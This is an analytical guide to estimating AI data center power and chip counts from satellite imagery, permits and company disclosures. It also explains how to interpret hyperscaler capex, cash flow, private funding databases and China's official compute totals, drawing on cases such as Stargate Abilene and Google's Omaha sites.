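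Analysts who know a data center's address can follow its construction in free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program. Each pixel is ten meters wide, which is enough to show land clearing and new buildings. At Abilene, the clearing began around May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Identifying equipment takes commercial images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and counting the fans on a chiller takes pixels of about 30 centimeters. A recent image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts buy few of them.

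| Equipment | Appearance from above | Use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Large blocks with wide round fans | Cooling capacity |
| Air-cooled chillers | Container-sized boxes with many small fans | Cooling capacity |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain rectangular boxes beside the building | Rough guide to peak power |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Power generated on site |
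| Substation | Gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables; in China often a building | Limit on power from the grid |

A large flat-roofed building with loading bays and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse.

Satellite images are a necessary check on company statements about construction. On April 21, 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and part of the foundation was still exposed in late August. The Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and in its April announcement it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

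It is hardest to determine when the chips start running, because this happens indoors. At Abilene, Epoch AI relied on indirect signs. In an image from September 26, 2025, cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while Building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it. OpenAI had said that Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering them in June. Epoch AI considered three months long enough to install 50,000 chips, and on September 30 Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of Building 1 to late September. For Building 2, it used the completion date in a state filing, December 24, after checking that images were consistent with it.

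A building can look complete from above before it is running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, and on April 17 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four buildings were running, with a total capacity of 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. The estimate had been twice the true figure, and Epoch AI moved the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23.

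Epoch AI has counted all eight buildings as operational since November 1, with 824 MW of IT power. Oracle confirmed six of them in September but gave no date for the last two, and the newest satellite image is from July. Epoch AI assumed that the last two would take as long to finish as Building 3 did, so a quarter of the site's listed capacity is an extrapolation. Thermal images could reduce this guesswork by showing whether the cooling equipment gives off heat. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones, and in March 2026 the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

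### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, the number and width of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then convert capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

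The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity, which is slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better information about a site, Epoch AI sets the peak PUE at 1.4, or at 1.2 if the company is a hyperscaler.

One test of the model comes from a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and from these the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted capacity is

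144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but both are cooling capacities, so the match does not test the next step, from cooling to IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2, and the formula would give an IT power of 175 to 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW for each finished building, and Cleanview's *Omaha* gives the first building's capacity as 87 MW. Spare towers may explain part of the gap, since operators install extra cooling in case a unit fails. Google may also run the towers well below their rated capacity. Without adjustment, the formula would overestimate the building's IT power by a factor of more than two.

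For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources for total power, including direct reports and its own models. Their values ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW across eight buildings. Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building, which it judged the most trustworthy and consistent value, for a total of 1.18 GW. Crusoe had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, so the implied peak PUE is 147 ÷ 103 = 1.43, close to the default of 1.4.

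In September 2026 Oracle told investors that six buildings with a total of 618 MW were ready for its customer, which is exactly 103 MW per building. The statement is good evidence that six buildings were ready, but weaker evidence of each building's power, because Oracle and Crusoe may both have quoted the same design figure.

Comparing sources can also expose mistakes. Epoch AI's notes on Abilene describe a 200 MW substation as large enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each, the buildings would need 294 MW at peak. The gas plant could supply the remaining 94 MW. If the ten turbines that Crusoe ordered in December 2024 make up the 360 MW plant, each generates 36 MW, and the five in place by September 2025 could add 180 MW.

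Companies report IT power for some sites and total power for others. The developer Vantage's figure of 1.4 GW for its Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, is IT power. Epoch AI converts this to about 2 GW of total power to account for hot Texas summers and the site's closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water and uses more electricity.

### From megawatts to chips

If a company discloses how many chips a site has, analysts can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling at all:

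IT power = number of chips × chip power × server overhead × IT overhead

The server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches. For Nvidia's racks of 72 B200 chips, Epoch AI puts the two factors at 1.53 and 1.14. Each Abilene building has 50,000 of these chips, and Nvidia rates each chip at up to 1,200 watts, so the formula gives

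50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 = 105 MW

This is within 2 percent of the 103 MW that Crusoe reported. Also multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a total overhead of 2.44, so the rule of thumb that a data center draws twice the rated power of its chips is too low for these racks.

Usually the number of chips is the unknown, and analysts turn the formula around:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

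For 103 MW, this gives about 49,200 chips. Analysts then multiply the number of chips by each chip's H100e value. A B200 equals just over 2.5 H100e, and Epoch AI lists 127,000 H100e per building for the disclosed 50,000 chips.

Satellite images do not show which type of chip a data center uses, and this is the weak point of the estimates. When a company does not disclose the type, Epoch AI looks up which chips the owner was buying at the time and assumes they took one quarter to install. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPU v6e and TPU7x chips.

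This assumption matters a great deal because chips improve quickly. Omaha has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* and *Google Papillion* give the same IT power for two other Google sites nearby, but 339,000 and 101,000 H100e, respectively. Omaha's first building has an estimated 40,000 H100e in 79 MW, and Epoch AI expects a fifth building to have ten times as much compute with the same power when it opens in 2028. If Google replaced the chips in an old building with new ones, the building's compute could rise several times over with little change on the outside.

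Epoch AI has also revised its compute estimates without any new construction. An earlier version of its *Google Omaha* put the first two buildings at 108,000 H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI now gives 88,000 for the same 158 MW.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who worked on *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because it is hard to extract the number and type of chips and their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The Google sites support Heim and Pilz's argument about chips. Images work better for estimating power, but the margins of error are still wide.

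### How accurate the power estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's result was 77 to 118 percent of that value.

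The range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than new data. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates.

Epoch AI's broader figure is more useful for a site without disclosures. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value should be between 71 and 140 MW 80 percent of the time. Errors in the power estimates also carry over into the hub's cost estimates, which assume a fixed cost per gigawatt.

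A fair test would compare a cooling estimate made in advance with a later disclosure. Abilene does not provide one, because Epoch AI already had Crusoe's figure when Oracle made its statement. Colossus 1 in Memphis gives an idea of the spread. Its cooling equipment pointed to somewhere between 200 and 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the published capacity was 300 MW. (The guide's author had helped to annotate the images for Epoch AI's hub, so it is not an independent review.)

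Substations gave a narrower estimate at Colossus. The local utility had published a plan showing one substation of 8 MW and another of 150 MW. A third appeared later and looked about as large as the second, which suggested a total of roughly 300 MW. The utility later said that the developer had requested 300 MW.

### Where the method fails

The worst known error came from mistaking one type of cooling for another. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over closed pipes and remove far less heat per fan than cooling towers, which evaporate water. The mistake is understandable, because Fairwater's fans are 20 feet (6.1 meters) wide, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, and look much like the tower fans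 at Omaha. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the finished building at 369 MW of IT power, or roughly 520 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4.

Estimates of Fairwater's future size have changed as well. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW from four buildings by late 2027, but labeled the figure more speculative than its others. By May 2026, Microsoft had changed the design and was preparing the site for nine smaller buildings in place of the later ones in the original plan. Epoch AI now expects eleven buildings in total and 2.26 GW of IT power by May 2028. Grid plans were also a poor guide to what would exist in 2026. The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand there that year, nearly three times the estimated power of the one building in operation.

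Permits also go out of date, because they describe what a builder intended at the time, and the builder may later change the size or the schedule. Some local governments do not put them online, and practice varies even more between countries. Companies may also break a permit's terms. The developer of Colossus 1 had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, so an estimate of the site's own power supply based on the permit would have missed more than half of them. The developer removed the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

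The cooling model doesn't work for buildings with no visible fans to count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, but for now it has to use other evidence to estimate such buildings. Analysts also miss many sites below about 100 MW, because these attract less news coverage and may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Together, these smaller sites could hold a significant amount of compute.

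Satellite images also do little to identify who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes a campus where two new buildings were under construction in May 2026, but Epoch AI did not know whether Microsoft would rent them. Its entry for Omaha lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Even when analysts know that two companies share a data center, how they divide it is often secret.

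### How much of the world's compute the hub covers

Epoch AI estimates its hub's coverage by dividing the compute at the hub's sites by all AI compute deployed worldwide, which it estimates from chip sales. When the hub opened in November 2025, its 13 American sites had 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100e, or about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 16, 2026, the hub had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

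The first percentage was a share of all chips delivered to customers, while the latest is a share of deployed capacity only, which is smaller. This change explains a little of the increase, but most of it comes from added sites and growth at those already listed.

The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold are running. Assuming that installation takes six months instead of three raises the calculated coverage for the end of 2025 by a third.

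The world total comes from chip sales, so dividing the hub's compute by 46 percent only gives back the figure Epoch AI started from and cannot confirm it. Epoch AI also uses site data to estimate what SpaceXAI owns and part of what Amazon owns. It leaves those estimates out when it uses ownership data to estimate which chips a site has.

The latest version of the hub has 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total power, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 is now the largest by IT power as well as by compute, with 1,246 MW, up from 946 MW in the November data. The sites are not representative of the world. Most are American, and the hub mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, such as Huawei's Horinger site in China, which Epoch AI estimates has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. National shares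 calculated from the hub would partly reflect these selection rules.

### Datasets built from announcements

Before the hub, the main public dataset came from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and relied on what owners disclosed. Pilz and three colleagues ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. The language model GPT-4o extracted about 2,500 possible systems from them, and the researchers checked these by hand. They also drew on supercomputer rankings and other published lists. A system qualified if, when it opened, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

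They calculated peak power from the chips:

power = chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers all computing equipment other than the chips. With a PUE of 1.10 for 2025, the calculated power for Colossus 1, which has 200,000 chips, is 200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 MW, close to its published 300 MW. For systems whose owners had reported their power, the correlation between reported and calculated values was 0.97. But systems in the dataset differ enormously in size, so a high correlation is easy to get even if many individual estimates are well off.

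The larger problem was coverage, which the researchers put at 10 to 20 percent. They found 20 to 37 percent of the H100 and H200 chips produced by the end of 2024, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. They found 43 percent of Meta's reported H100s and about 5 percent of Google's. Nvidia gains from publicity about its customers' projects, while Google used its TPUs itself and had little reason to say where they were. Satellite images can supply some of the information that companies don't disclose. For example, the hub includes three Google sites around Omaha with a combined 639,000 H100e.

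The older dataset is still better for history, because it goes back to before 2019 and includes many systems that the hub omits. Announcements also tend to state the type of chip, which analysts have to infer from images. But their dates are less reliable, because the researchers usually used the date a system was first reported as its opening date, and expected this to be a few weeks to a few months late.

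### Why SemiAnalysis gets different rankings

SemiAnalysis bases its commercial model on much the same evidence as Epoch AI: permits, property records and satellite images, which it processes partly with computer vision. It also requests public records and uses data on power consumption. It follows thousands of facilities, including many too small or too old for Epoch AI's hub, and estimates who uses each building. SemiAnalysis sells these figures, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

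SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also define a site differently. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, highest, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), a newsletter article. SemiAnalysis treated several campuses as one AI supercomputer if fast network links allowed them to train a model together. Epoch AI instead groups buildings that are usually less than 10 km apart and have the same hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

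Adding the sites together resolves much of the disagreement over Omaha. Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) each have 237 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's data, or 711 MW in total. As one site, they would rank fourth in the hub, behind Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene.

The estimates for Columbus are harder to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimated more than 1 GW of computing capacity there, about 500 MW of it for AI. Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* gave 303 MW of IT power, even though it used images taken after the SemiAnalysis ranking came out. SemiAnalysis may have included more campuses, or the two may disagree about how much of Google's equipment runs AI. The SemiAnalysis grouping is a better starting point for estimating how large a model Google could train across linked campuses, while Epoch AI's separate sites are more useful for estimating the load at a particular place on the grid.

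## Reading AI investment figures

Capex in a listed company's accounts, which includes spending on the chips and buildings that analysts count, is the most reliable investment figure because the company must follow accounting rules and auditors examine each full year. The other sources, roughly from most to least reliable, are company forecasts, national accounts, databases of private funding, project announcements and consultancies' market totals.

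### What the hyperscalers spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, is much smaller and closes its quarters at different times. It spent about $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Company guidance for 2026 | Left for October–December |
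|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | about $48 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $63–73 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | about $52 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | $49–59 billion |

These quarterly figures use different definitions. Microsoft includes new finance leases, which work like purchases on credit. Meta includes the principal it repaid on such leases during the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Amazon's cash purchases came to $77.3 billion, but Fitzgerald's total is higher because he adds finance leases. The differences are small at present but grow when a company leases heavily. For comparisons with cash flow, Epoch AI uses only cash payments for property and equipment, which it takes from the companies' filings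 with the US securities regulator.

None of the companies reports how much of its capex goes to AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, as well as the robots and satellites mentioned in D'Innocenzio's (2026) Associated Press report, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Fitzgerald puts capex at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, at $51.1 billion, or 65 percent of the company's total. His growth rates imply that Amazon's capex rose by about $24 billion from the second quarter to the third, and that AWS accounted for only about a third of the rise. Counting the whole increase as investment in AI data centers would probably greatly overstate that investment.

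AWS and its competitors also buy equipment for ordinary storage, databases and websites. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* estimates that about 75 percent of the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex is for AI. Readers cannot confirm this outside estimate from the companies' accounts.

The split between short-lived and long-lived assets is more reliable, because some companies disclose it. About 75 percent of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Microsoft's total capex rose 30 percent over that year, so its spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Growth in total capex can therefore understate how fast a company is adding chips.

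Investment figures can also overstate growth in compute when prices rise. Amazon raised its 2026 spending guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion in July because memory had become more expensive, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. If higher prices explain the whole increase, the extra $20 billion buys no additional compute.

### Spending that does not appear as capex

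A company that builds a data center records the cost as capex. If it signs an ordinary lease on a building that someone else pays for, it records rent over the following years and no capex. Meta has done this on a large scale. According to EMARKETER, its commitments for future data center leases rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026. That increase was about three times its capex for the quarter.

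Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta has committed to invest 20 percent, or $8.2 billion, and outside investors supply the other $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether even Meta's 20 percent will appear in its reported capex.

Leasing also affects how much computing equipment a dollar of capex buys. Because Oracle leases its data centers, the "vast majority" of its capex goes to computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's, some of which pays for land and construction.

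Google now sells some of its TPU chips. It counts chips made for customers as inventory until they are sold, so they never appear in its capex. Tom's Hardware's *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time* reports that Google's inventory had quadrupled to $10 billion by the middle of 2026. As these sales grow, Google's capex will reflect less of its chip production.

Companies also disclose purchase commitments, which are orders they have agreed to pay for later. Google had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate. These commitments cover energy and inventory as well as equipment. The equipment becomes capex on delivery, so adding commitments to future capex would count it twice.

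### What the companies plan to spend

Guidance is less reliable than reported capex, but it comes from people who know which orders the company has placed. In 2026 it was too low at first. The four companies' combined forecast was at least $640 billion in January and $720–745 billion in July, and it narrowed to $720–740 billion by October.

As part of the October change, Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed other companies' late deliveries of data center capacity and said that demand still exceeded supply. A cut in guidance can therefore reflect a shortage of supply, and analysts should look for the reason before treating it as a sign of weaker demand.

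Subtracting what a company has already spent from its guidance is a quick check on whether the guidance is plausible. Microsoft's remaining $52 billion fits Hood's statement that capex would exceed $50 billion in the last quarter. Google and Meta would have to spend far more than in any previous quarter to reach their guidance. The financial journalist 董 calculates in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场* that Amazon would have to cut its spending by 37 percent from one quarter to the next. Amazon says that demand for its cloud exceeds supply, so it seems more likely to exceed its guidance than to make such a cut.

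The companies have not given spending totals for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". The dollar figures come from analysts. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for the four companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives about $1.1 trillion, up from $777 billion in 2026 and $416 billion in 2025. The chart's description labels the 2026 figure as actual spending, although the companies have not yet reported their last quarter.

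### Capex against operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before it invests. Subtracting cash capex gives free cash flow, and when that turns negative the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the five hyperscalers' accounts since early 2023. Cash capex had grown about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent, so capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if those trends continued.

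The combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft has almost certainly overtaken their combined operating cash flow. In the third quarter, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion and its capex, net of equipment sales and incentives, was $75.9 billion, which left free cash flow of −$33.5 billion. Free cash flow was −$9.1 billion at Google and −$2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft's was still positive, but it would have needed to be $44.7 billion, almost half the company's revenue, to offset the other three. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow, according to Epoch AI's trend.

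The exact quarter is less certain. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter, within the range Epoch AI got by starting its cash flow trend at different dates. Over the twelve months to September, the four largest companies still had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down 70 percent from a year earlier. The balance could also turn positive again for a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash over the holidays.

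Individual companies followed the projection less closely. On Epoch AI's trends, Google's free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, but Google's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta's in the third. Data centers don't account for all of Google's third-quarter shortfall, since some of it came from a European Commission fine and the inventory of TPUs for sale.

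These companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because they pay for servers up front but spread the cost over the years of use when they calculate profit. Google assumes servers last six years, so buying $6 billion of them reduces its profit by $1 billion a year. But the buildout now depends on lenders, because capex exceeds cash flow. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion nine months later, according to 董. Analysts expect the gap between capex and cash flow to widen, with the five companies' capex rising by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their cash flow by about $340 billion, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026).

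### Computing infrastructure in the national accounts

National accounts cover every company in a country, including those that publish nothing. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure (data centers, hardware and networking) reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. With GDP at a little over $31 trillion, that is roughly $440 billion a year.

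Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four largest hyperscalers alone were spending at a rate of about $530 billion a year in that quarter. This is compatible with the GDP figure because company accounts include foreign data centers and Amazon's warehouses, while the GDP figure covers only computing investment inside the United States. Statisticians don't record whether a server runs AI or other software, so the 1.4 percent is an upper limit for AI investment.

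The share also doesn't measure how much AI adds to GDP. Many of the servers come from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. A $1 billion shipment of Taiwanese servers adds $1 billion to investment and about the same amount to imports, so it adds almost nothing to GDP.

### How databases count private funding

Most AI developers are not listed on a stock exchange, so figures for their funding have to come from databases of deals. Stanford's AI Index uses data from Quid, which identifies AI businesses by searching company descriptions. The index counts private investment in those that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only venture capital. It takes the deals from Preqin, another data company, and selects companies by Preqin's industry categories and by keywords in their descriptions,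 such as "machine learning" or "computer vision".

For 2025, the AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, while the OECD puts venture capital for American AI companies at about $194 billion. The AI Index figure is almost 50% larger, partly because it covers more kinds of investment. Both figures depend on how companies describe themselves. If a delivery company starts calling its software "AI-powered", the total can include its whole funding round, even if the company spends the money on delivery vehicles.

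The minimum deal size hardly affects the totals, because a few huge rounds dominate them. Deals above $100 million made up 73 percent of the OECD's global AI total for 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, equal to 14 percent of the AI Index's figure for the United States. SoftBank, the main investor, paid in stages until December. A database that dates rounds by their announcement will therefore show a jump in the first quarter, although most of the money arrived later.

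The AI Index reports $12.4 billion of AI investment in China for 2025 and 23 times as much in the United States. These figures are a poor measure of the two countries' investment in AI. Chinese national and local governments put money into companies through state-backed "guidance funds", and deal databases miss much of it. Large Chinese companies also pay for AI from their own budgets, and this spending does not count as a funding round. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages almost $18 billion a year, more than the AI Index's total for all of China. The AI developer DeepSeek had taken no outside investment when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Its parent, a hedge fund, had paid for everything, so DeepSeek's funding counted as zero.

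The ratio of 23 to 1 compares how much investors put into private AI companies in each country. It excludes state funding and the largest companies' own spending. Including both would not necessarily shrink the US lead, because American hyperscalers' $416 billion of capex in 2025 was larger than the whole US total in the AI Index.

### Counting the same dollar several times

Some of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them chips or computing time. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in OpenAI. OpenAI rents compute from Oracle, which buys chips from Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia invests another $10 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends all of it renting a new data center from Oracle. Oracle spends $10 billion on equipment for the site, including $7 billion paid to Nvidia.

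| Transaction | Where it appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI | Private funding databases | $10 billion |
| OpenAI rents compute from Oracle | Oracle's cloud revenue | $10 billion |
| Oracle buys equipment | Oracle's capex | $10 billion |
| Nvidia sells chips to Oracle | Nvidia's data center revenue | $7 billion |

Adding up these figures gives $37 billion of AI investment, but only $10 billion of equipment exists. If Oracle borrowed the money for the equipment, including new debt would bring the total to $47 billion. To avoid counting the same money more than once, an analyst has to pick one stage and use it throughout. Capex is best for measuring what companies have built, and funding rounds are best for measuring how much developers have raised.

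Circular deals also make demand harder to judge. In the example, $7 billion of Nvidia's $10 billion comes back as revenue, so Nvidia's own money funds part of its sales. Critics see this as a sign that chip sales overstate what customers would buy with their own money. The argument has limits, since OpenAI also has paying users and other investors, and nobody can say which dollar paid for which chip. Circular deals don't affect estimates of the number of chips, because the chips exist regardless of who paid for them.

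Paper gains on such investments also cause confusion because companies count them as profit. If a company owns 10 percent of a developer and new investors buy in at a valuation $100 billion higher, the company can record a $10 billion gain without receiving any money. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, which also rents Amazon's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that 69 percent of Google's $112 billion profit in that quarter came from its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Google's free cash flow was negative in the same quarter.

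### Testing an announced project

Announcements are much less reliable than financial accounts, but we can use a cost per gigawatt to compare them with the data centers that exist. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. The cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

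Stargate's upper figure of $500 billion would pay for 500 ÷ 38 = 13.2 GW of IT power. The Abilene site has 824 MW in Epoch AI's data, so its cost is

0.824 × $38 billion = $31.3 billion

or about 6 percent of the $500 billion. Counting only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed, with 618 MW, gives $23.5 billion, or just under 5 percent. Six other US sites had no computing power in early 2026.

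The partners have spent more than this, because the model includes a building only once it is running. If they had done half of the construction work for another 5 GW, they would have spent another 5 × $12 billion ÷ 2 = $30 billion, and the total would almost double. The test shows how much of the plan is in use, so an analyst who wants to know how much the partners have spent needs the accounts of Oracle and the other companies involved.

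For Abilene, the model gives a computing equipment cost of $21.4 billion (0.824 × $26 billion), or about $54,000 for each of the site's 400,000 B200 chips. SemiAnalysis's rack prices come to $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, excluding the network that connects the racks, so the estimate is plausible, though perhaps a little high. Google's accounts support the model's split between equipment and buildings. Servers and networking made up about 65 percent of Google's technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 68 percent in the model.

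The model is less suited to comparing individual sites. It uses the same cost for every type of chip, although Google and Amazon pay less for their own chips than Nvidia's customers pay for theirs. Local wages, tax breaks and discounts also vary.

OpenAI has also described Stargate as a commitment to build 10 GW. Abilene's 1.18 GW of total power is 12 percent of that target, twice its share of the $500 billion. The two targets imply $50 billion per gigawatt, well above Epoch AI's figure. The $500 billion may include costs beyond the first set of chips and buildings, or the partners may expect future equipment to cost more. A percentage of Stargate completed is hard to interpret unless it specifies dollars or gigawatts.

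### Market totals from consultancies

The largest numbers come from market research firms, and they are the least useful for tracking AI capability. In September 2025 Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would reach nearly $1.5 trillion that year. That total included $298 billion for smartphones with generative AI features and $90 billion for AI personal computers, most of which people would have bought anyway. It also included $209 billion for AI chips and $268 billion for AI servers. Servers contain chips, so unless Gartner subtracted the overlap, the total counts some chips twice. The AI server figure is much closer to what the hyperscalers' capex measures than the $1.5 trillion total is.

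## Estimating China's AI compute

Analysts have less public information about AI compute in China than in the United States. Nvidia reports revenue from Chinese customers, but Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, is not listed on a stock exchange and does not publish its chip sales. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, so its data do not show how many Alibaba or ByteDance owns. Public permits are also scarcer. At Stargate Abilene, analysts could consult a power plant application and state filings with completion dates. For one building at Huawei's Horinger site, the nearest equivalent was a local government announcement that the owner had filed the building's completion papers.

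US export controls also give buyers a reason to hide their purchases. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and companies that get them anyway use middlemen and shell companies. Companies that legally rent such chips abroad have little reason to disclose it. The Chinese government publishes national totals for computing power, but in units that analysts have to convert.

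### Converting an official total

China's official measure is "intelligent computing capacity" (智能算力), the combined peak speed of the country's AI computing equipment. Officials give it in PFLOPS or EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, or a million teraflops). In October 2026 an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146 percent in a year. 周 and 赵 (2026) reported the figure for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, but did not say how many bits per number it assumes. Converting the figure to H100 equivalents requires dividing it by the speed of an H100 in the same number format, so the result depends on which format is assumed.

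| Assumed format of the 2,592 EFLOPS | Speed of one H100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 teraflops | 1.3 million H100e |
| 16-bit | 989 teraflops | 2.6 million H100e |
| Standard 32-bit | 67 teraflops | 39 million H100e |

The 32-bit result is impossible because it would leave almost no AI compute for other countries. Earlier announcements indicate which of the other two is right. A Xinhua report on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics gives 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, labeled FP16 (16-bit floating point), up 177 percent from a year earlier, which implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), from the government research institute CAICT, gives 788 EFLOPS for that month, also in FP16. The September figure continues the same series, so 2.6 million H100e is almost certainly the right conversion.

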